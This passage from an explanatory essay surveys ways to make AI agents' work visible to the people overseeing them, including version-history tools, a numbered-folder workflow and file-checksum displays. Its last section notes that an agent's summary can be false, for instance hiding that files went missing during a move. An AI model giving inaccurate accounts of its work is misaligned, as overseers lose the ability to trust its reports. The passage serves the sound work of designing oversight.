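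A diagram can also show a program's history. Guo (2026) describes EvoGraph, a tool that records the versions a developer and an AI produce, including abandoned attempts, so the developer can compare, merge or return to them. In a study with 20 participants, the tool addressed difficulties developers had reported, such as tracing changes. This could make it easier to undo an agent's mistake once someone notices it.

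### Agents in ordinary folders

A simpler way to make an agent's work visible is to keep it in files that people can already open. Van Clief and McDermott (2026) propose this in *Interpretable Context Methodology* for jobs with a fixed series of steps. Each step has a numbered folder with plain-text instructions and a place for the output. A single agent works through the folders in order.

If Maya corrects the first step's output before the second step starts, the agent continues from her version. She can change an instruction in a text editor or reorder the steps by renaming folders. Each step loads only the files it needs, which may also improve the agent's work, because language models do worse when relevant facts are in the middle of a lot of irrelevant text.

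The method is less convenient in some ways. A person has to rerun any step that fails and decide what to do when the job could go more than one way. Because steps run one after another, the method doesn't suit jobs that need several agents at once.

The files in such a system show what went into a step and what came out, but not how the language model got from one to the other. Van Clief and McDermott therefore go too far when they say, "There is nothing to explain because nothing was hidden." If the model overlooks an important source in the research step, its notes may still look complete.

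The method also assumes that people understand folders. A student who thinks of all files as being in one bucket may not see why the numbering matters, and a cloud folder can list an output whose contents aren't on the disk. But Maya could at least open a file to check that an instruction, such as one to leave the turbines folder alone, was still there.

### What a display can get wrong

A display that shows everything can be hard to use. Chou and colleagues cite Samir Passi's argument that showing all of an agent's activity isn't feasible, and that what is worth showing depends on the person and the task. They also mention an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues on AI-written code. Programmers made faster, more targeted edits when the pieces that would probably need editing were highlighted, but highlighting based only on the probability the model had assigned to each piece didn't help.

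Explanations in words can raise people's trust in a system that is wrong, as Green found. A well-written paragraph about how the simulation finds its files might also make Maya overestimate her understanding.

Chou and colleagues' diagram doesn't seem to have made people complacent in this way. Developers who had it trusted the agent slightly less than those without it. They were a little more confident in their answers, with a median of 5.4 out of 10 compared with 4.9, but that difference could easily be chance.

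An agent's explanation can also be false, and a display that repeats the agent's summary would repeat any errors in it. It is safer to build the display from the harness's record and the files themselves.

For some jobs, those records could support a rule like the one for the water tank. If an agent only moves and renames files, the same contents should exist before and after. A program could take a checksum of each of the 400 files on Maya's shared drive before the agent starts and again when it finishes. The display could then show 400 files before and 397 after, and name the missing three, regardless of what the agent reported. It would have to count unreadable files separately, because a file that appears only as a cloud placeholder may or may not be lost.

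This display would still not show a broken path, because all 400 files could survive the move. To reveal that fault, it would also have to show which scripts read which files, and its designer would have to know that this matters.
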